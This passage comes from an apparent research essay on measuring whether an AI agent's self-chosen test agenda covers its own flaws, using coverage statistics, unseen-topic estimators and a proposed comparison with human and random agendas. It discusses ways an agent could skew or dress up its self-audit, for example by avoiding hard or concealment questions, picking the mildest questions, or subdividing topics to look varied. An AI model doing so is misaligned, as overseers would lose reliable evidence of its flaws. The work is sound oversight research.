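| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 | 11% |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3-8B | 1,395 | 27 | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 | 10% |

GPT-4o asked much the same questions whichever model it was studying. It wrote 41 types of task about legal texts for itself and 42 for Llama, 41 and 43 about humour, 40 and 44 about poetry, and 32 and 28 about recipes. The topics hardly changed even though Llama failed far more often and GPT-4o could track Llama's performance and adjust the difficulty.

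The topics changed a great deal when a different model set the questions. Sonnet 3.5 covered most of the areas that GPT-4o had reached and some that it hadn't, including languages for alien species and systems modelled on synaesthesia. GPT-4o judged novelty in both cases, so Sonnet's higher total of task types doesn't come from leniency toward its own ideas. That total partly explains Sonnet's 46 clusters, though, because the software only recognised a cluster if it contained at least 16 types of task.

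Sonnet also favoured certain topics, even though it produced twice as many types of task as GPT-4o. Nine of its clusters have "quantum" in their names, including quantum-inspired music, linguistics and storytelling. Together they contain 633 types of task, more than a fifth of Sonnet's output, while no GPT-4o cluster has the word in its name.

Sonnet's wider range of questions didn't make each one more likely to expose a failure. GPT-4o failed about one in ten of Sonnet's questions, nearly the same rate as on the questions it wrote itself. Sonnet found roughly twice as many failures mainly because it asked twice as many new questions.

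An agent's choice of topics can greatly affect how many failures it finds, because failures were concentrated in a few topics. In its own experiment, GPT-4o was scored as failing 45% of the 31 types of advanced mathematics task, but none of the 168 types involving emotional dialogue, legal texts, metaphors or recipes. If it had investigated only those four topics, it would have found no failures. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because GPT-4o often judged the answers to open-ended tasks itself. In a survey, people generally agreed with the automated scores but found them slightly too generous.

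Lu and colleagues also repeated the GPT-4o experiment with three random seeds, for 500 rounds each, and found roughly the same spread of tasks every time. They call this a stable "capability signature" of the subject, but the comparison with Sonnet shows that the spread depends heavily on which model sets the questions. An overseer who saw the same spread in three runs might reasonably conclude that it gave a complete picture of the subject, when the runs agreed mostly because the same model set the questions each time.

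The novelty filter can't correct this, because it only rejects proposals that resemble earlier ones and can't add missing topics. About 20% of GPT-4o's proposals still passed the filter after 5,000 rounds, so the model had not run out of new questions. That rate could be a starting point for estimating the number of unseen topics, but the estimate would not include topics that GPT-4o would never propose.

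None of the 25 cluster names suggests a study of deception, flattery or concealment, but this is only weak evidence that the models avoided those topics. The instructions called for tasks that reveal capabilities and surprising failures, and the format allowed only a single exchange of text with a pass or fail score. That format suits a riddle much better than a test of whether a model admits its mistakes over a week of work. All three models are also several generations old. Repeating the method with current models and instructions about safety would take few resources, and the results would be far more informative about today's agents.

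### Copies that converge

An overseer might hope that a team of agents would cover more ground than one. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel on the alignment problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The agents invented and tested their own methods and shared findings on a forum. They scored 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would if trained on correct answers.

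One team received no further guidance. In a second team, each agent got a different starting direction, short and deliberately vague. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes one example, which was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation (drawing out what a model already knows without labelled answers).

Claude sorted the ideas into eleven families, such as self-training, where a model learns from its own outputs. Wen and colleagues measured how widely each team was spread across these families using *Shannon entropy*, which is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of agents working in each family. If nine agents work in nine different families, the entropy is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. If six work on self-training and the other three each work in a different family, it is about 1.4 bits, and if all nine work in the same family, it is zero.

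The undirected team quickly narrowed to a few families of methods, especially self-training, while the directed team kept working on a wider range. The directed team also improved faster and finished with a higher score. It reached 0.97, while the best of four existing methods scored 0.23 after two of the researchers had spent a week tuning them.

Some of this convergence could have been sensible, because an agent that reads on the forum that self-training works has a good reason to try it. But a test from the project's development suggests that habit also contributed. Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments, when it had no results to copy, and the pool was again heavily skewed toward directions such as self-training. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but did not remove it.

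There was only one team of each kind, so chance may explain some of the difference between them, and Wen and colleagues didn't validate the development tests at full scale. The agents were also choosing methods for a question that someone else had set. Copies that choose questions about themselves might converge less because their options are more varied. Or they might converge more because they get no score showing that a neglected direction would have worked.

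In the report, Wen and colleagues think it is debatable whether automated researchers need good taste in ideas or only diverse ones. Diversity may well be enough if every idea gets a score, since the bad ones soon score poorly. Without such a score, if nine agents propose nine different safety questions, someone still has to judge which of them matter.

### Models that write their own training questions

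The most detailed measurements of narrowing come from R-Zero, a training method in which one copy of a model writes mathematics problems and another solves them. The solver attempts each problem several times. If s is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the writer's reward is the smaller of s and 1 − s, which is highest when s is ½. This encourages the writer to write problems at the limit of the solver's ability. R-Zero also subtracts a penalty for problems whose wording resembles others in the same batch.

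Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Diverse* that the repetition penalty fell steadily during training while the problems became more repetitive. They call this a "diversity illusion" and trace it to two weaknesses in the penalty. It compares problems only within a batch, so the model writing them can reuse ideas from earlier rounds. It also compares only wording, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits counts as different from one about cars and wheels, even if both require the same pair of equations.

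To correct this, Li and colleagues gave the system a memory of earlier problems. They also had a model turn each problem into a short program, so that the system could compare problems by how they are solved instead of how they are worded. With these changes, the solver kept improving for five rounds, while R-Zero usually stalled or declined after three.

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of the narrowing under R-Zero happens between the first and second rounds. Measures of repeated wording stayed flat throughout, so they did not detect it. By the fifth round, only 6.4% of the problems from the larger of two models were at a useful level of difficulty.

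They blocked a random 15% or 25% of the writer's vocabulary, reselected for every batch, so that it couldn't settle into fixed phrases. With 25% blocked, 17.6% of the larger model's problems were usable, and the solver's average score rose by 4.4 points. The same setting made the smaller model's solver slightly worse, and blocking vocabulary also did harm when the writer was a larger model than the solver.

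An overseer who checks a self-study agenda for repetition should compare what the questions test, not how they are worded. For example, an agent could ask whether a system gets dates, distances and prices right and still test only recall. The overseer should also compare the agenda with earlier ones, because an agent that varies its questions within each week can repeat the same set every month.

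But the cause of this narrowing may not apply to an agent studying itself. In R-Zero, training changes the question writer's parameters after every batch to favour whatever earned a reward. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that a model trained in a similar way kept more variety in its outputs when the question-writing role received no training. An agent that spends a week studying itself usually has fixed parameters, so it should avoid this effect unless its developers later train it, or its successor, on the agendas that overseers liked.

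Training doesn't always narrow the questions a model asks. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) compares arithmetic problems that a model wrote one at a time during training with 6,400 that it wrote beforehand, in 400 batches of 16. The problems from training were considerably more varied. The paper suggests this is because a model struggles to follow an instruction such as "generate diverse", but can respond to feedback about which problems its solver finds difficult.

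Claude's skewed pool of research ideas fits this explanation, because Claude also wrote it before it had any results to respond to. An overseer who needs a pool of 600 questions may be tempted to have the agent write them all in one go. The pool could then have the same gaps as the agent's agenda, so comparing the two would reveal very little.

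## Measuring how much of the question space an agenda covers

To judge how much of the question space an agenda covers, an overseer needs a way to sort questions into strata and decide how much weight each stratum deserves. If the agent designs this scheme, the scheme may have the same gaps as the agenda.

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), an analysis of the EU's AI Act, declines to score the Act against existing lists of AI risks for a related reason. It argues that without an agreed reference list, any choice of taxonomy or level of detail for matching entries would be arbitrary. An overseer who has to judge an agenda before such a list exists can use more than one map of the question space and check whether the judgment changes.

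### Three ways to draw the map

The most common kind of map is a taxonomy of risks, preferably crossed with the settings where they might appear. The rows could be concealment, flattery and arithmetic errors, and the columns could be short conversations, coding work and long unsupervised tasks. The settings matter because a system that admits its mistakes in conversation may leave them out of its notes after a day of coding. *ATBench* (2026), a set of test cases for AI agents, crosses eight sources of risk with 14 kinds of failure and ten kinds of harm. That makes 1,120 combinations, so an agenda of 100 questions, each covering one combination, would cover less than a tenth of them.

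A taxonomy misses whatever its makers didn't think of, and it may also be designed for a different purpose from the overseer's. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which is meant for audits, points out that some governance frameworks list what an organisation should do to manage risk instead of measurable properties of the AI system. A company could complete every item in such a framework and still learn little about how its system behaves.

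A map can also come from the questions themselves. Software converts each question into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then groups questions whose numbers are close together. Nobody has to choose the categories in advance, and the clusters may show that forty differently worded questions are about the same thing. But clusters can form only around questions already in the pool, so the map leaves out any topic the pool lacks. The software may also group questions by subject matter instead of by what they test, so that a question about honesty in cooking advice is grouped with questions about recipes.

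The third kind of map is a list of past incidents. Everything on it has happened, but it leaves out failures that nobody noticed, so successful concealment hardly appears. What gets listed also depends on how good the safeguards were. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that the agent's environment gave way in 20 of the 22 cases in its incident record. An agent with the same tendencies behind a stronger barrier might have caused no incident. The paper also finds that incident reports and evaluation research don't yet use the same terms, which makes it hard to tell which existing tests cover which incidents.

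Since the maps have different gaps, an overseer can use one to check another. An incident that fits no cell of the taxonomy shows that a row or column is missing. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for policy analysis, compares its list of governance failures with an outside collection of incidents and doesn't force every incident into a category. This seems like good practice, because the leftover incidents show what the list omits.

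### Comparing an agenda with the map

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of strata that contain at least one question. By that measure, the agent that chose 98 easy questions and 2 hard ones from the pool of 10,000 had perfect coverage, because it reached both strata. A useful measure must also account for how the agent divided its questions among the strata.

*Total variation distance* does this. If aᵢ is the share of the agenda in stratum i, and qᵢ is the share that the map calls for, then:

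distance = ½ Σ |aᵢ − qᵢ|

The distance is 0 if the two divisions match and 1 if they have no stratum in common. The pool is 90% easy and 10% hard, so the distance for the agent's agenda is ½ × (|0.98 − 0.90| + |0.02 − 0.10|) = 0.08, which means the agent would have to replace 8 of its 100 questions to match the pool.

The distance is only 0.08, even though the agent asked just a fifth as many hard questions as a proportional agenda would include. Those hard questions were the ones that would have revealed the serious flaws. The overseer should therefore check the ratio of aᵢ to qᵢ in each stratum as well as the total distance. The overseer could also set the target shares by importance instead of by the number of questions in the pool. If the target were half hard questions, the distance would be 0.48.

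Chance alone also produces some distance, so an agenda's distance should be compared with that of random draws from the same map, not with zero. Random draws of 100 questions from this pool would have an average distance of about 0.02, and only about one in 500 would contain two or fewer hard questions, so chance is unlikely to explain a distance of 0.08. With 22 strata of equal size, however, the average for random draws of 100 questions would be about 0.18.

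The *effective number of strata* measures variety. It is the exponential of the Shannon entropy, calculated with natural logarithms:

effective number = exp(−Σ aᵢ ln aᵢ)

The effective number of strata is 5 for an agenda that divides its questions equally among five strata and 1 for an agenda that puts them all in one. It is 1.10 for the 98/2 agenda, compared with 1.38 for the pool.

This measure depends on how finely the questions are divided into strata. Suppose the 9,000 easy questions are split into nine strata of 1,000, and the agent's 98 easy questions are spread evenly among them. The agenda's effective number rises to 9.5, compared with 10 for the pool. By this measure, the same 100 questions are now 95% as varied as the pool, up from 80%, although the total variation distance is still 0.08. An agent that helps define the strata could therefore make its agenda look more varied just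 by subdividing its favourite topics.

Short agendas also tend to look less varied than the system's habits of choosing questions. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) shows the same effect in small samples of language models' answers, sorted by meaning. Suppose a model gives five kinds of answer, and the second is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. A sample of ten answers will miss at least one kind on average. An overseer should therefore be wary of comparing the effective number for 20 questions with that for 2,000.

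### How much of a regulatory map benchmarks cover

The best measurements of coverage so far are of public benchmarks, whose questions people chose, so they are only indirect evidence about agents. They define the question space using a list in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers model capabilities and tendencies that could contribute to large-scale risks. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), following the code is voluntary, but a developer that complies is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the AI Act.

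*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the code's 13 capabilities and nine tendencies. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the questions and could place each in more than one category. On a sample of 597 questions, the model agreed well with human experts, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

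| Category in the code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Pursuing goals harmfully or seeking power | 15 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Replicating, improving or modifying itself | 0 |
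| Automated AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 |

The ten categories not shown here have between 11 and 9,502 questions each. Of the 22 categories, 17 have at least one question, so coverage is 77% by the simplest measure. But the three largest categories account for 93% of all category labels, and the effective number of categories is about 3.7.

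Prandi and colleagues also grouped the categories under the code's four main risks and calculated coverage of 88.2% for harmful manipulation, 1.7% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control. The manipulation figure depends heavily on how categories are assigned to risks. The code doesn't assign them, and the team put hallucination and bias under manipulation. If only the 642 questions about manipulating, persuading or deceiving counted, coverage of manipulation would be 0.3%, the lowest of the four.

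Prandi and colleagues found that the public evidence didn't cover the subjects in the empty categories, though these subjects may still be tested elsewhere. They chose mostly benchmarks that leading developers cite in public, such as MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and none of the six was built to test autonomous agents. They acknowledge that companies also use specialised evaluations, which are often confidential.

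Newer benchmarks have begun to fill the gaps, though unevenly. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examines 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. Only six directly test an agent's own tendencies, such as scheming or resisting shutdown, while 26 concern pressure from users, the environment or other agents. The survey rates coverage of robustness and reliability as very low, although reliability is one of the three largest categories in *Bench-2-CoP*. These results are compatible because the studies covered different benchmarks and defined reliability differently, so an overseer who compared only the category names would be misled.

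Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, then built a public scoreboard around the code's four risks. It tests 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks, and loss of control now has its own score. They caution that coverage is still uneven and that some harms may be missing. Of 21 surveyed people who tried the scoreboard, 20 said they understood what a score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it didn't represent. This suggests that an overseer should receive a list of the empty strata along with any coverage figure.

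In a wider review, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) classified 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 170 test for known risks in predetermined ways, 33 investigate risks that people anticipate but don't yet understand, and only two look for risks that nobody has foreseen. Just 34% of the benchmarks come with a statement of which risks they leave out.

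### Breadth and depth

An agent could score perfectly on every measure so far by asking one question in each of the code's 22 categories. The agenda would reach all the strata, have an effective number of 22, and be at zero distance from an equal division. An agent that had to meet a coverage target could produce such an agenda quickly.

An agent that tests each category only once would learn very little about each one. If a system hides its mistakes 5% of the time, a single test has a 95% chance of missing this. The agent would need 59 independent tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 59 tests each, 22 categories would take 1,298 tests, and the 1,120 combinations in ATBench would take about 66,000. With a fixed amount of computing time, covering more categories usually means running fewer tests in each.

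A stratum can contain thousands of questions and have almost no depth. Prandi and colleagues found 9,502 questions that supposedly test whether a model can process several kinds of data, but most only describe a picture or diagram in words. Most of the 813 questions about misalignment with human intentions test knowledge of ethical theories, largely from philosophy exams, so a model could answer all of those correctly and still deceive its users.

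Shallow tests may also make a system look better than it is. Only five of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks in the 2026 survey let agents use real tools in isolated software environments or work with live websites and services. According to the survey, more realistic benchmarks consistently find higher rates of unsafe behaviour than less realistic ones testing similar risks. Also, 24 of the 40 measure only safety, so they can't distinguish a safe system from one that refuses every request.

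Emmerson and colleagues test each item in more depth by using four variations, which change things such as the wording or tone, and also place the request in a simulated work setting with documents, earlier messages and some pressure to finish the task. When they count only the worst result for each item instead of the average, the models' scores fall by 14 to 37 points.

Part of that fall would occur even if rewording made no difference, because the lowest of several noisy scores is below their average. Some variations may also have changed the question. A human reviewer judged that 83% of the sampled variations still tested the same harm. But if a system does behave well under one wording and badly under another, asking only the first question would have shown no problem in its stratum.

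It therefore seems best to report depth separately for each stratum. The overseer could record how many questions the agent asked there, how often it repeated each one, and how realistic the most demanding test was. An overall percentage would hide the difference between a stratum tested with one multiple-choice question and a stratum tested with a week of realistic work.

### Estimating what the agent hasn't reached

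These measures can find gaps only in known strata. Other statistical methods estimate how many categories a sample has missed without identifying them. Ecologists use these methods to estimate how many insect species live in a forest after catching only some of the insects. Applied to an agenda, they would estimate how many topics it has missed.

Suppose an agent asks 100 questions on 20 topics, and five of those topics come up only once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next question will be on a new topic is the number of topics seen once divided by the number of questions, or 5/100 = 5%. The method works by treating each question as if it came after the other 99. Five of the 100 are on a topic that no other question covers, so 5% of the questions were new relative to the rest. According to The Fuzzing Book, a guide to software testing, Alan Turing and his assistant I.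 J. Good invented the method.

The *Chao1* estimator gives the total number of topics:

total ≈ S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

Here S is the number of topics seen, n is the number of questions, and f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of topics seen once and twice. In the example, this gives 20 + 0.99 × 25/4, or about 26 topics, of which the agent has reached roughly three-quarters.

Chao1 is easiest to understand when all topics are equally likely. If each topic is expected to come up λ times, the numbers of topics seen zero, one and two times should be roughly in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2, so the number seen zero times is about f₁²/(2f₂). If some topics are more likely than others, the expected number of unseen topics is at least this large, so Chao1 is best treated as a minimum. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) tested two related estimators on artificial data. They gave the right answer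 when all species were equally common but did worse than the paper's own method in every other case.

By these two estimates, about six topics remain unseen, but together they have only a 5% chance of coming up next because the agent rarely chooses them. Neither estimate measures how serious the topics are, and a topic that the agent would choose once in 500 questions could be the one that matters most to the overseer.

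Estimates from short agendas are also very unstable. If one of the five topics seen once had come up a second time, Chao1 would give about 23 topics instead of 26. If one of the two topics seen twice had come up only once, it would give about 38.

#### What software testers have learned

Software testers use the same estimates in *fuzzing*, running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find any that crash it. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each route through a program's code as a species. Böhme fuzzed a widely used image library for a week. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found 4,944 routes, with 447 seen once and 70 seen twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would take a new route was about 7 in a million. By the Chao1 estimate, the fuzzer had found 77.6% of the routes it could reach. By 24 hours, the estimates were about 0.8 in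 a million and 98%.

The fuzzer never caused a crash, and testers can use the method to judge roughly how reassuring that is. A crash would have counted as a new species, so the chance that the next input causes one is at most the chance that it reveals anything new. Testers call the chance that the next input exposes an undiscovered bug the *residual risk*. If an agenda has turned up no serious flaws, an overseer could apply the same reasoning by counting a flaw as something new even when its topic is familiar.

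The first estimate of the total was too high. The counts at 12 hours imply about 6,370 routes, but after a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 and the estimate had fallen to 5,408. An overseer with 100 questions should expect much larger errors than a tester with 63.6 million inputs.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) explain in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the chance of discovering a particular error rises as a fuzzer learns from its results. Estimators based on a constant chance therefore substantially underestimate the risk, and an engineer might have to continue testing for orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated level of safety. The same problem would affect an agent that plans each question in light of earlier answers.

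One proposed solution is to continue until the number of items seen once falls to the number seen twice, by which time learning from feedback supposedly makes little difference. The agenda with five items seen once and two seen twice wouldn't qualify, and neither would Böhme's fuzzer after 24 hours, with 95 and 42. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) have published a plan to test this rule in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*. They note that earlier evaluations found that estimators tend to underestimate the total.

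The Good–Turing estimate can also be too high when one test covers several items. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth input enters a long, unexplored part of a program. The number of code sections seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate becomes 10.21, although a probability can't exceed 1. They recommend counting the inputs that contain at least one such section instead, which gives 3/100. On real programs, this reduced the typical error to a fifth of its previous size. An agent's question can also cover several topics. For example, a test of whether the agent admits a coding error after a long task concerns honesty, coding and long tasks. If all five topics seen once came from the same question, the better estimate would be 1% instead of 5%.

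### Comparing two investigators

*Capture–recapture* uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how much both have missed. Biologists use it to count fish by marking the ones they catch, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one investigator finds 20 flaws in a system and another finds 25, with 10 flaws on both lists. The second investigator found half of the flaws the first one found. If the searches were independent, the second investigator probably found about half of all the flaws, so the total is about 50 (20 × 25 / 10). Together they found 35 different flaws, which leaves about 15 undiscovered. With numbers this small, a total anywhere from 35 to the low 60s is plausible.

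The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the investigators are independent. Suppose there are 50 flaws, but the investigators are copies of one model with the same favourite topics, and 16 flaws are on both lists. The estimate falls to about 31. Since they have found 29 flaws between them, the overseer would conclude that only two remain, when there are actually 21. The estimate can also be too high if the investigators divide the topics between them. If they had only two flaws in common, the estimate would be 250.

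Someone must also decide when two findings are the same flaw. "Hides failed tests" and "leaves errors out of its summary" could be one flaw or two, and treating them as one would increase the overlap and lower the estimate. The overseer should decide how to count such cases before seeing the lists, or at least report the estimate both ways.

### Questions with no chance of selection

All these estimates cover only the questions the question-setter could have asked, which may be far fewer than those in the full question space. Böhme acknowledges an equivalent limit in his work with the fuzzer AFL, where his statistical claims "hold only over AFL's search space". A question with zero probability of being selected will never appear in the agenda, and its absence won't affect the number of topics seen once or twice.

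Prandi and colleagues studied six benchmarks with almost 200,000 questions in total, none of which covered five of the categories listed in the code, including evading human oversight. The counts alone would not have suggested that anything was missing. Every category with any questions had at least five. Because none had exactly one, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, which implies that further questions from the same sources would never reach a new category.

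Capture–recapture also misses flaws that no investigator would ask about. Suppose two investigators study a system with 80 flaws, but neither would ever ask about 30 of them. They search the other 50 independently. One finds 20, the other finds 25, and 10 flaws are on both lists, so the estimated total is 20 × 25 / 10 = 50. Adding ten more investigators with the same training would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 50.

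Repeated runs by one model are therefore a poor basis for these estimates, even when the runs agree closely, as GPT-4o's did across three random seeds. Investigators from different model families should give a better estimate, and a person with no access to the agent's agenda would probably be more independent. Even they may have read many of the same papers about AI risk, so it is safer to treat an estimate of the total number of questions as a minimum. A high estimate of how many questions remain is a good reason to keep looking, but a low estimate may mean only that the investigators think alike.

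## Comparing an agent's agenda with human-set and randomized questions

An agent's agenda can't show which questions the agent would never ask, so it is more informative to compare it with an agenda set by people and one drawn at random from the pool of candidate questions. The random agenda gives an unbiased sample of the pool, and the human agenda shows whether an informed choice can do better than chance.

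No one seems to have published such a comparison for an agent that studies itself, so the design is still a proposal.

### Running the experiment

The experiment could use the earlier pool of 10,000 questions. Crossing 400 questions with 25 settings would produce the full pool, so no one would have to write each question individually.

1. Several authors write questions without seeing one another's lists. They include people outside the company and models from other families.
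2. People who won't choose any agenda sort the questions into strata by subject and difficulty. The overseer freezes the pool by publishing a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. The agent writes 100 questions about itself before it sees the pool. It then reads the pool and chooses 100 questions from it.
4. A human panel chooses another 100 from the pool, with the same instructions and background material.
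5. A random number generator draws a third set of 100, using a seed that an outsider supplies.
6. An editor rewrites the three sets in one format, shuffles them together and keeps the key secret. A question on two agendas appears once and counts for both.
7. The same investigators answer every question without knowing who chose it.
8. Graders see only the question and the evidence, and decide whether there is a flaw and how serious it is.
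9. The overseer opens the key and compares flaw yield, severity-weighted yield and coverage.

The agent writes its own questions before seeing the pool because seeing the pool can bring to mind topics it would have missed. If none of its own questions concern concealment but many of those it picks from the pool do, it probably overlooked the topic until it saw the pool.

If the panel and the agent received different instructions, their agendas could differ for that reason alone, because small changes in wording can redirect a whole agenda. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, had AI agents choose their own research topics, though not topics about themselves. In one development run, the instructions set the field to computer science, and none of the agent's 15 candidate questions concerned a societal problem. The next version removed the field and suggested societal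 problems, and 14 of 15 candidates concerned them. Other instructions changed too, so Fujimura treats this as an observation, not a controlled result.

#### What the agent passed over

The overseer should also record which questions the agent considered and declined, with its reasons. Fujimura's agents recorded this for 77 candidate questions over five runs. One agent dropped a question about whether software for separating sounds preserves faint bird calls, because it couldn't get access to the software. Someone else can check a reason like that. In a self-study, an overseer could ask an engineer to estimate the cost of investigating a question that the agent had called too expensive.

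A written list makes omissions visible even without stated reasons. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent ran more than 100 experiments trying to improve an image-recognition system. Its brief listed several directions that the agent never proposed, including repeating experiments with different random seeds, which would have helped show whether its small gains were real. The agent kept working on whatever had recently succeeded, a habit the paper calls "success-chasing".

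The same agent's explanations were a poor guide to its behaviour. Late in the project, it repeatedly wrote that it should switch to a fundamentally different approach, but then proposed another small change to the existing one. An overseer should therefore give more weight to what the agent chooses than to the reasons it gives.

#### Investigators who miss things

Weak investigators can hide a biased choice of questions. Suppose they notice 60% of the flaws behind easy questions but only 20% of those behind hard ones. They would then find about 2.5 flaws using the agent's 98 easy and 2 hard questions, and about 2.8 using a random draw. Investigators who noticed every flaw would find 4.5 and 6.6.

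Planted flaws can reveal this problem. In *AuditBench* (2026), an agent investigates a model that researchers have given a hidden behaviour, so they know the right answer. An overseer could plant flaws that a few easy and hard questions could uncover, then count how many the investigators find. Vague findings don't count under the *AuditBench* grading instructions, and the same rule makes sense here, so "The system is sometimes unreliable" shouldn't count as a flaw.

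Investigators also need a minimum effort requirement that they can't waive. Kirgis and colleagues required 48 hours of exploration before an agent could start writing its paper, but let another agent end that period early if it judged the exploration sufficient. The minimum should vary with a question's stratum, since hard questions take longer, but never with who chose the question. The overseer can then report flaws per hour as well as per question.

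Grading may also be less accurate for hard questions. Lu and colleagues found that their automated judge agreed less with people on tasks those people considered very difficult. An agenda with more hard questions would therefore have less reliable results unless people grade at least the hard ones.

### How many questions the comparison needs

With 100 questions in each arm, the number of flaws found is very weak evidence of a difference between the arms, because chance alone would put the agent ahead of the random arm about one time in five.

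The number of questions needed in each arm to tell two flaw rates apart is approximately:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two flaw rates. Using 1.96 allows a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. With rates of 4.52% and 6.6%, n is 7.85 × 0.1048 / 0.000433, or about 1,900. Two arms would need about 3,800 investigations, some of which might take weeks.

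The skew in the agenda shows up much sooner, since a random draw of 100 questions has about a 0.2% chance of including 2 or fewer hard ones. If the agent chooses hard questions 2% of the time, an agenda of about 80 questions gives an 80% chance of detecting the skew.

This part of the comparison also takes very little work, because nobody has to answer the questions. An overseer could ask for an agenda in each of five fresh sessions to see whether the skew persists. Several panels could choose questions separately, since one panel may favour a particular topic.

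Severity-weighted yield falls in between. If flaws behind hard questions count ten times as much, the expected yield is 0.10 points per question for the agent's agenda and 0.34 for the random one. Individual results vary more, but the gap is large enough that about 500 questions per arm would be enough to detect it.

The overseer can also estimate the effect of the skew without answering the agent's questions. The agent's share of hard questions is 8 percentage points too low, and hard questions reveal flaws 26 percentage points more often than easy ones, so the skew lowers the flaw rate by 0.08 × 26, or about 2.1 points. If investigators answered 100 random easy questions and 100 random hard ones, they could estimate this effect to within about 0.8 points. This shortcut assumes that the agent's hard questions are typical hard questions, and investigators would have to answer them to find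 out whether the agent had picked the mildest ones.

Checking many strata risks false alarms. With 22 independent strata and a 5% risk in each, there is about a two-thirds chance that at least one will look skewed when none is. The overseer should therefore name the strata of most concern before seeing any agenda.

### What each result would mean

| Result | Likely explanation | What would help to confirm it |
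|---|---|---|
| The agent finds fewer flaws than chance and neglects strata where flaws are common | Question-selection bias | The same gap in several fresh agendas |
| The agent covers every stratum in proportion but still finds fewer flaws than chance | It chooses the mildest questions within strata | Independent ratings of how demanding its questions are |
| The agent does about as well as chance, and the panel does better | No visible bias, but no skill at finding flaws either | A larger sample, or instructions to look for failures |
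| Chance does better than both the agent and the panel | Shared habits, perhaps from the same literature | A panel from another field |
| The agent does better than both | Real skill, or a preference for minor or similar flaws | Severity scores and a count of distinct flaws |
| All three find almost nothing | A sound system or weak investigators | The share of planted flaws found |

An agent that outperforms both alternatives would be good news, but the other two agendas would still be needed. Suppose the agent chooses 60 hard questions and 40 easy ones and finds about 20 flaws, three times as many as random selection would be expected to find. Its 20% flaw rate can't be used as an estimate of the pool's rate, which is 6.6%, and it might have found all 20 flaws without asking any questions about concealment. The overseer should check whether the human-set or randomized questions revealed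 serious flaws in any stratum that the agent left out.

To choose better questions than people or random selection would, an agent needs a good idea of where its own flaws are. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) compared models' predictions about their own behaviour with what the models did in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, and found that current models have only a limited idea of their flaws. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved a simple arithmetic problem correctly and predicted that adding a misleading statement wouldn't change their answer. With the statement added, GPT-5.5 gave a particular wrong answer in 9 of 10 trials, and Gemini gave it in all 10.

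An agent could still choose good questions without special insight into itself, by using general knowledge of how language models fail. Zeng and colleagues also found that training improved the predictions made by the three families of open models they tested. An agent could therefore choose better questions than a human panel, but an overseer has little reason to assume that it will.

### Correcting the agent's findings by reweighting

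If the overseer knows how likely the agent was to choose each question, it seems possible to correct the findings without a random arm. Each finding counts in inverse proportion to its selection probability:

estimated flaw rate = (1/N) × Σ fᵢ/pᵢ

The sum covers the questions the agent investigated, N is the number of questions in the pool, and f and p mean the same as in the covariance formula. In the example, each easy question the agent asked stands for about 92 questions, and each hard one stands for 500.

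On average, this gives the correct rate of 6.6%. But the correction depends on two hard questions, and there is a 49% chance that neither reveals a flaw. If the easy questions yield flaws at their usual 4%, the estimate will be 3.6% when neither hard question reveals a flaw, 8.6% when one does, and 13.6% when both do. The corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 45 random questions.

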